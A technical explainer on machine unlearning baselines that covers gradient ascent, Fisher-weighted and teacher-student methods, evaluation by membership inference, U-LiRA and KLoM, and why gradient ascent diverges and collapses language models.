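# Gradient ascent, Fisher-weighted updates and teacher-student matching as machine unlearning baselines

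## The unlearning task and the three families of baseline

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Much of the early work responded to the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask an organisation to erase their data. Erasing a record from a database is simple, but Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that a model trained on the record still keeps the information. Removing it from a neural network is harder because training spreads the effect of each example over millions or billions of numerical weights. Researchers have since applied unlearning to mislabelled data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge in language models.

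The original model is trained on the full dataset D. The forget set F contains the examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set R contains the rest of D. The retrained model is trained from scratch on R alone, using the same procedure as the original. An unlearning method tries to turn the original model into one that behaves like the retrained model.

Retraining is the standard because it defines the influence of F as the difference between a model trained with F and one trained without it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) stress in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a retrained model may still classify a forgotten example correctly, because it generalises from similar examples in the retain set. Unlearning should remove only the extra accuracy that came from training on the example itself. That extra accuracy is large for unusual examples,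 such as a photo of a cat labelled "chair", and close to zero for typical images. Driving accuracy on the forget set to zero is therefore often a mistake. Training is also random, so retraining with different seeds produces slightly different weights, and the target is strictly a distribution of models.

Retraining from scratch is a practical standard for small image classifiers. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) retrained models from ten random initialisations for each of nine combinations of data set and architecture. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) used 100 retrained models as their reference. Developers don't retrain large language models for each deletion request because it would cost too much. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware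 and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models. Retraining also requires the developer to keep the full data set, which *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) names as its main drawback.

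*Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), guidance from the French data protection authority CNIL, says that a developer that still holds the training data should consider retraining whenever the burden is not disproportionate. The developer may batch several requests into one periodic run. Developers have one month to answer a request, with a possible extension of two months. *AI and GDPR*, CNIL's announcement of its recommendations, accepts that cost or technical impossibility can sometimes justify a refusal.

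Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to follow the same probability distribution as the retrained one. Plain retraining meets this requirement trivially. SISA reduces the computation by splitting the training data into N parts, training a separate model on each and having the models vote. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose part held the example. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) notes that this splitting is hard to reconcile with the evidence that large models gain from training on all the data together. The splitting also has to be in place before training starts.

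Approximate unlearning asks only for closeness. In one common formulation, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Proofs of this kind exist mainly for convex losses, the bowl-shaped kind with no separate valleys, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls them impractical for language models. The baselines in the following sections are approximate and, on deep networks, usually come without a guarantee, so experiments have to show how close they get.

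### Loss, gradient, Hessian and KL divergence

A loss is a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. For classifiers and language models it is nearly always the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the right answers:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes:

∇L(θ) = (∂L/∂θ₁, …, ∂L/∂θ_d).

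It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and ordinary training, gradient descent, takes many small steps the opposite way. The Hessian records how the gradient itself changes, in other words how sharply the loss curves:

H_jk = ∂²L / ∂θ_j ∂θ_k.

Where the loss curves steeply in some direction, a small change to the weights in that direction does a lot of damage. The Hessian, which describes this curvature, has about 120 trillion entries for a ResNet-18, a small image network with some 11 million weights. Practical methods therefore replace it with something easier to compute, usually the Fisher information or only its diagonal.

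KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are equal, and it is not symmetric. If p gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while q gives each 0.5, KL(p‖q) is about 0.37 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.51. A method's results can therefore depend on which of the two it minimises.

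All four quantities can be worked out by hand in a toy case that later sections reuse. The model is a single number θ, and its loss on a data point y is ½(θ−y)². The retain set is nine points with y = 1, and the forget set is one point with y = 11. The average loss over all ten points is lowest at their mean, (9×1 + 11)/10 = 2, so the original model is θ = 2. The mean of the retain set is 1, so the retrained model is θ = 1.

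The gradient on a single point is θ−y. At θ = 2, it is +1 on each retain point and −9 on the forget point. These gradients sum to zero, so training converges there. The Hessian is 1 everywhere. KL divergence compares probability distributions, so we treat the model's prediction as a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The negative log-probability of y is then ½(θ−y)² plus a constant, and the KL divergence between two such models a and b is ½(θ_a−θ_b)². Between the original and retrained models, it is ½.

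The loss on the forget point is 40.5 at the original model and 50 at the retrained one, so correct unlearning raises it by exactly 9.5. Anyone using a method that works by raising the loss would have to retrain the model to find out that the target is 50, and the same problem arises in much larger settings. The toy example is easier for every method than a neural network would be, because the toy loss is a perfect bowl with a single lowest point and a neural network's loss is not.

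### What the forget set contains

Most work on image classifiers uses one of two kinds of forget set. In random forgetting, F is a random sample of the training data. The retrained model should then do about as well on F as on fresh test data, because it was trained on neither and both come from the same source. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the probability of the two accuracies differing by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2|F|ε²), where |F| is the number of forgotten examples. For 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3%.

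In class-wise forgetting, F is every example of one class. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) show in *CoUn* how much this changes the target. They retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they removed a random 10% of the data, the retrained model still labelled 97.42% of the forgotten trucks as trucks. When they removed the whole truck class, the retrained model labelled none of them correctly. It labelled 69% of the trucks as automobiles, 13% as airplanes and 13% as ships, rather than guessing at random.

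A behaviour that is right when forgetting a random set of examples can be badly wrong when forgetting a whole class, and vice versa. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) states the general goal as matching the accuracy on held-out test data. This works for random sets but not for a forgotten class, where the right accuracy is zero. Pushing the model away from the correct labels is at least roughly the right direction for forgetting a class, but after forgetting a random set, the model should still predict most of those labels. Khalil and colleagues treat class-wise forgetting as the easier task because the forget and retain examples are less entangled.

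Language models also receive looser requests, to remove knowledge of a person, a book or a hazardous subject, which may have no definite forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give the example of forgetting Stephen King, which could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Deciding what to include is a policy choice. Yoon et al. would reserve the word "unlearning" for cases with a precise forget set and a retrained reference. The benchmarks TOFU and MUSE supply a retrained reference, but RWKU, on real-world knowledge, and WMDP, on hazardous knowledge, do not.

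Triantafillou and colleagues, by contrast, consider removing a whole concept a well-defined task, provided that the reference is a model retrained without any example of the concept, including examples that nobody listed. They reserve "unlearning" for this and call the removal of listed examples "untraining". The distinction matters in practice because, in work they cite on corrupted training data, methods built for listed examples failed badly when the forget set held only some of the corrupted ones.

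Unlearning results also depend on how the model acquired the knowledge. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied one unlearning method to two models that handle both images and text. The researchers had added invented facts by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. The models' knowledge of these facts collapsed within the first pass over the data, while knowledge from their original training faded much more slowly. Tests on invented facts may therefore make every baseline look better than it would on a real unlearning request.

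### Three ways to approximate retraining

Training lowered the loss on the forget set. Gradient ascent, the most direct approach, reverses the gradient step to raise that loss again. A common extension, gradient difference (also called NegGrad+ or NG+), adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage to performance on other data.

Some methods in the second family use the curvature of the loss around the original model to estimate where the minimum would move if the forget set were removed, then shift the weights there. Others add noise to the weights or shrink some of them, and Fisher information determines which weights change and by how much.

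Teacher-student methods work on the model's outputs instead. A frozen model, the teacher, supplies target probabilities, and training moves the student towards them on some data and, in some versions, away from them on other data. The result depends heavily on the choice of teacher. The ideal teacher would be the retrained model, but it isn't available, so these methods use substitutes.

The methods differ a good deal in what they require at the time of unlearning. The table lists these requirements for six methods that Cadet and colleagues tested.

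| Method | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Forget set | Original |
| Gradient difference | Forget and retain sets | Original |
| Fisher forgetting (noise) | Retain set | Original |
| Influence unlearning (weight shift) | Forget and retain sets | Original |
| SCRUB (teacher-student) | Forget and retain sets | Student; original as teacher |
| Bad Teacher (teacher-student) | Forget and retain sets | Student; original and a randomly initialised network as teachers |

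Some methods need additional data. For example, the method in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) builds its targets from a labelled held-out set that was not used in training.

Gradient ascent needs the least information of the three baselines, which explains much of its popularity for language models, where going back over even a small part of the retain set can take too much compute. But with so little information, it cannot always match retraining. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied models trained in stages, as modern language models are. They proved for a form of linear regression that two models trained on the same data in a different order diverge exponentially fast under gradient ascent on the same forget set, so at most one of them can stay close to a given retrained model. Their result does not cover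 methods that also use the retain set.

### Why the choice of baseline matters

A baseline is a known method that a new one has to beat, and almost any new method looks like an improvement against a weak one. According to Cadet and colleagues, most new methods for image classifiers were compared with only three baselines: gradient ascent, random relabelling of the forget set, and continued training on the retain set. They ran 300 trials for each of 18 methods to find good settings. Gradient ascent did poorly throughout, and they recommend gradient difference in its place. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) calls plain gradient ascent "a degenerate boundary case, not a method" and excludes it from a comparison of 14 language-model methods.

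A method can score well above a weak baseline and still fall far short of retraining, as Liu's figures from a 2023 unlearning competition show. On the organisers' scale, where higher is better, gradient ascent scored about 0.06, the winning entry about 0.12 and retraining about 0.19. The winner doubled the baseline's score but closed less than half of the gap between the baseline and retraining.

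Careless tuning can also weaken a sound baseline. Chew and colleagues compared RMU, which distorts a model's internal activations, with KL Min, which combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty. RMU won clearly at a learning rate (step size) of 0.00001, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on the same competition as Liu, guarded against this by tuning older methods on the final score. That is generous to those methods, but the contestants had developed their entries against the same measure.

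When Chew and colleagues tuned each of nine methods separately, gradient difference, one of the oldest, ranked first on one model and second on the other. But their ranking subtracts accuracy on the forget set from accuracy on the retain set, so a method scores higher the further it lowers forget accuracy. On one type of text-only question, gradient difference cut accuracy from 80% to 0% on the model where it ranked first. A model never trained on the forget-set subjects would probably still get some answers right, so a high rank is weak evidence that a method produces a model close to a retrained one.

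## Measuring how close an unlearned model comes to a retrained one

The simplest check for forgetting is to count a model's mistakes on the forget set. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular score of this kind, the gap between a model's accuracy on the retain set and on the forget set. A larger gap counts as better unlearning. For most forget sets this rewards the wrong behaviour, because a retrained classifier still gets most of the forgotten images right.

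Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, removed half the images of one CIFAR-10 class and retrained a ResNet-18 on everything else. The retrained model misclassified 9.47% of the removed images, and the original model misclassified none. Gradient ascent raised the original model's error on these images to 61.37%. This moved it from about 9 points away from the retrained model's error to about 52 points away, even though the high error looks like thorough forgetting. Gradient ascent also cut test accuracy to 85.98%, against 93.30% for the retrained model.

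For random forget sets, the bound from Mavrothalassitis and colleagues in the previous section gives a rough test of whether an unlearned model behaves like a retrained one. With 1,000 forgotten images, the probability that a retrained model's test and forget accuracy differ by ten points or more is at most about four in a billion. So if an unlearned model scores 93% on test images and 83% on 1,000 randomly chosen forgotten ones, it almost certainly doesn't behave like a retrained model. The bound is much less useful for small forget sets. For a five-point gap, it is 74% with 200 images and exceeds 100% with 100 images, where it provides no information.

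Better measures compare the unlearned model with a retrained model, or with models trained without the example in question. The table lists the four main measures from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Models needed | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | One unlearned, one retrained | Share of correct answers on each data set |
| Population membership inference | One unlearned, ideally one retrained for reference, and a small attack classifier | Outputs on forgotten and unseen examples, with one rule for all of them |
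| U-LiRA | Thousands of unlearned models | Outputs on one example, from models that unlearned it and models trained without it |
| KLoM | 100 unlearned, 100 retrained | Spread of outputs on one example in the two groups |

### Accuracy gaps

An accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the same data. Hsu and colleagues averaged the absolute gaps on the forget, retain and test sets and on a membership inference test. The average gap was 8.34 points for the original model, 21.25 for gradient ascent and 2.71 for gradient difference, so by this measure leaving the original model unchanged was much better than using gradient ascent.

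A small gap is weak evidence of success, because two models can have the same accuracy and make their mistakes on different images. The toy example from the previous section shows a related problem with loss. The retrained model, θ = 1, has a loss of 50 on the forget point y = 11, and so does θ = 21, which is equally far from 11 on the other side. The loss on the forget point therefore can't distinguish these two models, although the KL divergence between them is ½ × 20² = 200. They do differ in average loss on the retain set, which is 0 at θ = 1 and 200 at θ = 21.

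### Membership inference with one rule for all examples

Neural networks are usually more confident on examples from their training data than on new ones. A membership inference attack uses this difference to guess whether an example was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, use the term "population attack" for attacks that apply a single rule to every example.

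In the strongest population attack tested, the evaluator takes the forget set and an equally large set of unseen images from the same class, and splits both in half. The evaluator trains a logistic regression on one half of each set to distinguish forgotten from unseen images, using only the unlearned model's outputs. The evaluator then measures its accuracy on the other halves, where 50% is no better than guessing. The attack takes little compute because it needs only one unlearned model.

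Other versions train the attack classifier to separate training images from test images and then apply it to the forget set. For these, the right result is the one the attack gives on the retrained model, which can be far from 50%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Hsu and colleagues, the attack classified 77.5% of the forgotten images as training data even on the retrained model, probably because that model was confident on most of them anyway.

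A method can therefore overshoot the retrained model on this test. In a smaller experiment with five classes, the attack failed on 27% of forgotten images for the retrained model but on 58% after Certified Removal, a method based on a Newton step. Treating a higher failure rate as better would count this mismatch as a success.

### U-LiRA: a separate rule for each example

Some images are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them, and others are hard either way. This variation can swamp the small traces that training leaves on any one image. Hayes and colleagues therefore adapted LiRA, an existing attack that builds a separate rule for each example, and called the result U-LiRA. For an image x with label y, it works as follows:

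1. The evaluator collects two groups of "shadow" models, which serve only to show how outputs on x behave. Models in one group trained on x and then unlearned it. Models in the other never trained on x.
2. For each model, the evaluator records the probability p of the correct label, rescaled to log(p/(1−p)).
3. The evaluator fits a normal distribution to each group's values. Call the two densities N_u (unlearned) and N_n (never trained on x).
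4. For the model under test, with rescaled value o, the estimated probability that it once trained on x is N_u(o) / (N_u(o) + N_n(o)). Above ½, the attack labels x as a forgotten example.

Suppose the unlearned group centres on 3 and the other group on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. These centres correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 73% for the correct label. If the model under test gives 3, the attack calculates an 88% probability, from 1/(1 + e⁻²), that x was in the training data. A population attack could easily miss this, because 95% confidence is ordinary for an easy image that the model never trained on.

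The attack takes a lot of compute. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18s on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set. From each model they unlearned 40 forget sets of 200 images, all from the same class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Half of these were shadow models and half were targets, with 128 shadow models in each group for every image.

Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and the population attack were more than 78% accurate. After the two best unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the population attack, so weaker attacks had made these methods look more private than they were. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, though, so an attack that needs less compute may still help in choosing between them.

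U-LiRA also showed that every method made some forgotten images easier to identify than they were before unlearning. After gradient difference, the attack also did better on nearly 70% of the retained images in the class under test. Hayes and colleagues suggest that additional training on the retain set causes overfitting, which makes its members easier to recognise. One person's deletion request can thus reduce other people's privacy.

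They found similar problems in PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 invented ones, consisting of random strings, private details and false answers. They then tried to unlearn each invented group by further training on the other data. On the private details and false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%. The random strings were hardest to identify after two passes over the data, but by the tenth pass the model's loss on them had risen so far that the attack could identify them as accurately as before unlearning.

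Hayes and colleagues found that stopping gradient ascent separately for each string did not solve this. They dropped each string once its log-probability reached the average for models that had never trained on it, but many of the dropped strings kept losing probability because unlearning the remaining strings affected them too. U-LiRA was still more than 75% accurate at the end, even though the researchers had used targets that nobody would have in a real deletion request.

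### KLoM: comparing unlearned and retrained models directly

A broken model can get a near-perfect U-LiRA score. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) describes an unlearning method that returns a model with the same output for every image. On forgotten images, U-LiRA correctly predicts "unlearned", because the output matches that of other unlearned models. It makes the same prediction on unseen images, where it is wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 100% on the forgotten half of the test and 0% on the unseen half, which averages to 50%, the score for perfect unlearning.

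The practical version of U-LiRA allows this because the models in its "never trained on x" group have also gone through unlearning, with different forget sets. Damage that affects all outputs therefore appears in both groups and cancels out. The problem also affects models that aren't constant. With gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, Georgiev and colleagues got close to 50% just by setting the learning rate too high, which caused a 20% drop in validation accuracy. U-LiRA results therefore need to appear alongside accuracy. Hayes and colleagues discarded runs that failed each method's own success criteria, which gave them some protection.

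KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins, avoids the problem by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones. The evaluator trains 100 models on the retain set. The evaluator also trains 100 models on all the data and unlearns the forget set from each. Every model gives each image a margin, a number that is high when the model strongly favours the correct class. Sorting the margins into 20 bins gives one histogram for the retrained models and one for the unlearned models, and the score for image x is

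KLoM(x) = KL(retrained histogram ‖ unlearned histogram).

A score of 0 means the histograms match. An empty bin could make the divergence infinite, so Georgiev and colleagues give empty bins a probability of 0.00001. This caps the score at around 12, since the natural logarithm of 1/0.00001 is about 11.5.

The constant model does badly on this measure because all its margins fall in one bin. If 10% of the retrained models' margins fall in that bin and 90% in another, the score is 0.1 × log(0.1/1) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.00001), or about 10. Georgiev and colleagues also report the 95th percentile of scores in the forget, retain and validation sets, so large errors on unusual images show up even when the average is good.

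KLoM needs about 100 unlearning runs, compared with about 2,000 for U-LiRA, and doesn't assume that margins are normally distributed. But it requires 100 retrained models for every forget set, which limits it to small networks. Georgiev and colleagues introduced it with their own method, datamodel matching, which trains a model towards predictions of the retrained model's outputs. KLoM measures almost exactly what that method optimises, so independent tests of the method are especially valuable.

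Another limitation is that KLoM reduces each output to a single number, while a model's probabilities for the wrong classes can also reveal unlearning. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) found that methods for forgetting a whole class mainly lower that class's probability, without accounting for how the remaining probability is distributed. A model retrained without trucks, for instance, labels most trucks as automobiles. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's attack, MIA-NN, uses the probabilities of such neighbouring classes and detects unlearning by methods that had passed the usual tests.

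### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

Brimhall and colleagues framed the comparison as a game in which an adversary knows the training data, the forget set, the original model, and both the training and unlearning algorithms. The adversary receives one unlearned and one retrained model in random order and has to tell which is which. The unlearning method passes if the adversary can identify them correctly no more than 50% of the time.

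The adversary uses two scores. MIAScore is a standard membership inference score. Several methods had pushed it lower than retraining would, which made their models easy to distinguish from retrained ones. KLDScore is the summed KL divergence between the candidate's outputs and the original model's on forgotten images with random noise added. An unlearned model usually stays much closer to the original than a retrained one does.

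They tested four methods with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, running 128 trials for each setting. The adversary won more than 60% of the time for random forget sets of every size, and every time when the forget set was a whole class. KLDScore also identified every model from certified deep unlearning, a method with a formal guarantee, at every noise level they tried.

These results show that the unlearned models differ from retrained ones, but not necessarily that they retain information about the forget set. Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass the game when training itself is random, because the adversary can run the method and see which model matches. Retraining with a fixed random seed would fail for this reason, even though it removes all influence of the forget set. KLDScore may likewise reflect a model's general resemblance to the original. Passing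 the game would still be strong evidence of unlearning.

Hsu and colleagues looked for more specific traces by making slight changes to the forgotten images. For each image they drew 100 noisy copies and computed

r = (share that the unlearned model labels correctly) / (share that the retrained model labels correctly).

If the unlearned model classifies 90 copies correctly and the retrained model 60, r is 1.5. Values above 1 indicate residual knowledge, meaning that the unlearned model still recognises altered copies of an image it should have forgotten. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of size 0.03, more than 7% of forgotten images showed residual knowledge. Gradient ascent damaged recognition of the forget set too much, so its average r was below 1 even on unchanged images.

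A test that uses only the original images can miss residual knowledge. However, the 7% figure lacks a natural baseline, because Hsu and colleagues compared the retrained model with itself, which sets r to exactly 1. Two models retrained with different seeds would also disagree on some noisy images. Counting the images with r above 1 in that comparison would show how much of the 7% is ordinary variation.

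### Why one original model is not enough

Random variation affects all these measures. In one test, Hayes and colleagues trained 100 models on the same image and then made them unlearn it, varying only the order of the training data. U-LiRA's average estimate of the probability that the image had been in the training data was above 90%, but it misclassified the image for ten of the models.

Researchers often train one original model and run the unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, tested this practice by training 75 ResNet-18s with different seeds for each image data set and unlearning from each one ten times. With I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

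(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J),

where σ²_train is the variance due to the training seed and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the unlearning seed. More unlearning runs shrink only the second term.

For Bad Teacher, a teacher-student method, accuracy on a forgotten class had an average variance of 2.21 squared percentage points between original models and 1.66 between unlearning runs on the same model. Ten unlearning runs on one original model would therefore give a standard error of about 1.5 points. One run on each of ten original models would give about 0.6, but training those models would take more compute. For a 95% confidence interval one point wide, Lanyon and colleagues calculate that an evaluator would need about 45 original models with four unlearning runs each. Accuracy on the retained classes varied much less, so two original models would be enough.

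When Lanyon and colleagues removed a subclass by giving its images random labels, the unlearning seed caused more variation than the training seed. Few papers run nearly as many trials as Lanyon and colleagues recommend. Over three trials, Hsu and colleagues found an average gap of 2.65 points for their proposed method and 2.71 for gradient difference, but three trials are too few to establish which method is closer to retraining.

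### Relearning time

Relearning time is the number of passes over the data that a model needs to recover its performance on the forget set. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned each model until

L(model, F) ≤ 1.05 · L(original, F),

that is, until its loss on the forget set was no more than 5% above the original model's. As with the other measures, the target is the retrained model's value, which was 17.3 passes on average.

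This measure can detect information that remains in the weights without affecting the current outputs. The model unlearned with gradient difference did well on output tests. Its error on the forget set was 14.00%, compared with 9.47% for the retrained model, and the membership inference attack failed on 18.18% of forgotten images, compared with 22.50%. Yet both this model and the one produced by gradient ascent relearned the forget set in a single pass, even though the gradient ascent model had misclassified 61% of those images.

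Slower relearning isn't always better. SCRUB, a teacher-student method, needed more than 30 passes, so it also differed from the retrained model, but by relearning more slowly. The measure is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 6.7 passes across three retrained models, and results can depend on the learning rate used for fine-tuning. Fast relearning shows that the model is close to one that performs well on the forget set, but not where or in what form the information survives. Tests of internal representations, such as RULER, address that question.

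## Gradient ascent and why it diverges

Gradient ascent badly overshot the retrained model in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Hsu and colleagues. The update rule makes this likely because it does not depend on the retrained model.

### The update and the loop around it

Ordinary training subtracts the gradient of the loss from the weights. Gradient ascent computes the gradient on the forget set alone and adds it:

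θ ← θ + η∇L_forget(θ).

Here η is the learning rate. A run repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples from the forget set.
2. Compute the model's average loss on the batch, and the gradient of that loss.
3. Add η times the gradient to the weights.
4. Check the stopping rule, and either stop or return to step 1.

In code, gradient ascent differs from ordinary training only by a minus sign in front of the loss. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed this change as its main method for language models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used typical settings in *Negative Preference Optimization*, with batches of 32 examples, a learning rate of 0.00001 and ten passes over the forget set. With 200 forget examples, this is only about 60 updates.

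On the ten-point example, the original model is θ = 2 and the forget point is y = 11, so the gradient is θ − 11 = −9. With η = 0.1, the first step moves θ to 1.1. The gradient is now −9.9, and the second step moves θ to 0.11. The third takes it to −0.98. Each step multiplies the distance from 11 by 1.1, so after t steps

θ = 11 − 9 × 1.1ᵗ.

After ten steps θ is about −12.3, and after 100 it is about −124,000.

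The retrained model is θ = 1. The first step comes close to it, with a KL divergence of 0.005, but by the third step the divergence is 1.96, compared with 0.5 for the original model. An algorithm has no signal to stop at θ = 1, because the gradient there is −10, which is larger in magnitude than at the start.

Gradient ascent therefore needs an external stopping rule. For language models, *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) ends the run once three memorisation scores fall below their average on text the model never saw in training. This is a sensible target because a retrained model has not seen the forget set either. But an average ignores differences between examples. Even separate thresholds for each string did not work for Hayes and colleagues, because one update affects many examples at once.

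### Cross-entropy has no ceiling

The toy loss is a squared distance, so its gradient grows as θ moves away from the minimum. Classifiers and language models instead use cross-entropy, whose gradient neither explodes in the same way nor fades.

A network first produces a raw score, or logit, z_k for each possible answer k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j). If y is the correct answer, the loss is

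−log p_y = log Σⱼ exp(z_j) − z_y.

The gradient of the loss is p_y − 1 on the correct logit and p_k on every other logit. The table shows how the loss and the gradient change as the model forgets.

| Probability of the correct answer | Loss | Gradient on the correct logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | −0.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | −0.999 |

The loss has no upper limit, because −log p keeps growing as p approaches zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that a model can always raise the loss further by lowering the correct logit or raising the others.

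In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct logit shrinks to zero as the correct answer's probability rises towards 1, so the model settles. Gradient ascent lowers that probability towards 0, and the gradient grows towards its maximum size. It is 11% larger at a probability of 0.001 than at 0.1, even though the answer is already very unlikely. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* concludes that plain ascent has no stationary point, meaning no set of weights at which the gradient vanishes. In its test run, the loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps.

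Gradient ascent also raises each wrong answer's logit in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the most probable wrong answer gains the most. The model becomes confident in that answer when it should be uncertain.

In one extreme case, plain ascent drove the perplexity of OPT-2.7B to around 10⁷¹, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). The language model was being tested on forgetting the Harry Potter books. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of a word), so a perplexity of 10⁷¹ corresponds to a loss of about 163. This is far worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of about 10.8.

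### How the weights and gradients grow

Logits depend on weights, so runaway logits are likely to be reflected inside the network. In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) worked out where this happens in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers also found in every block of a standard language model.

Let m be the lead of the strongest wrong logit over the correct one. With C possible answers, the loss L satisfies

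m ≤ L ≤ log(1 + C·eᵐ).

If the loss grows without limit, m must do so too, and the logits become arbitrarily large. The last layer computes the logits as z = W·a, where W is its weight matrix and a is the output of the layer before. Two cases are possible:

- If a stays bounded, W has to grow without limit.
- If a does not stay bounded, the gradient on W becomes arbitrarily large at some steps. Its size is the size of the logit gradient times the size of a, and under ascent the logit gradient stays away from zero.

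A further theorem extends the result on gradient growth to earlier layers. It assumes that a stays bounded, that the layers in between pass some signal back in every direction, and that the gradient keeps a fixed share of its length along the direction that W amplifies most. The theorem only requires the signal passed back to be positive at each step, but the proof requires the stronger condition that it stays above some fixed positive number.

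Garg and colleagues assume that the loss goes to infinity and derive the consequences, but they do not prove that ascent always takes it there. Their theorems cover MLPs trained by pure ascent, which lack the attention layers that let a language model combine information from different parts of a text. Their experiments added a retain term to ascent, but the gradients still behaved much as the theory predicts. In 1,000 updates on Phi-1.5, a small language model, gradient norms reached about 100,000.

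Their remedy limits the weights. It builds on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + ABᵀ.

Garg and colleagues replace ABᵀ with φ(ABᵀ), where φ is a bounded function applied to each entry, such as tanh or a sine. No entry of the update can then exceed 1 in size, however large A and B become. They apply this only to the MLP layers, where they had seen the fastest growth. With a sine, gradient norms stayed between 10 and 100.

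On Phi-1.5, the bounded version scored 0.94 out of 1 on the paper's main measure of forgetting, close to retraining, and general performance did not drop. But in the same comparison, an unbounded LoRA adapter scored 0.79 when it was trained to make the model's answers more uncertain, without ascent on the loss. Changing the loss may therefore work nearly as well as bounding the weights. The evidence at larger scale is also unclear, because the paper reports forgetting scores for a 70-billion-parameter model as 0.85 to 0.92 in its text but 0.42 to 0.48 in its table.

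### Catastrophic collapse in language models

Zhang and colleagues named the practical failure "catastrophic collapse" in 2024. They ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat using TOFU, a benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. The model learns about all the authors, then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

TOFU has two main scores. Model utility summarises performance on everything the model should retain. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, based on the probability each assigns to wrong answers relative to correct ones. A forget quality near 1 means the test detected no difference, and Zhang and colleagues treated anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

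Under gradient ascent, utility quickly fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, because the model kept moving away from the retrained one after passing it. The outputs turned into repeated words or gibberish. Forget quality peaked at the sixth update for the 1% forget set and never reached 0.05 for the larger sets.

Stopping early can hide the divergence. Garg and colleagues note that gradient ascent's published TOFU scores come from choosing the best checkpoint of an unstable run. Choosing a checkpoint by forget quality requires a retrained model for comparison. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best stopping time that carried over between tasks.

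Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to how quickly the model diverges. In a linear classifier with input x, the ascent gradient for an example is (1 − p)x, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. Once the model has forgotten the example, p is close to 0 and the gradient is almost exactly x. Each step then moves the weights by about the same amount, so the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues consider some divergence unavoidable because unlearning has to undo training, so they try to slow it.

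### Negative preference optimization

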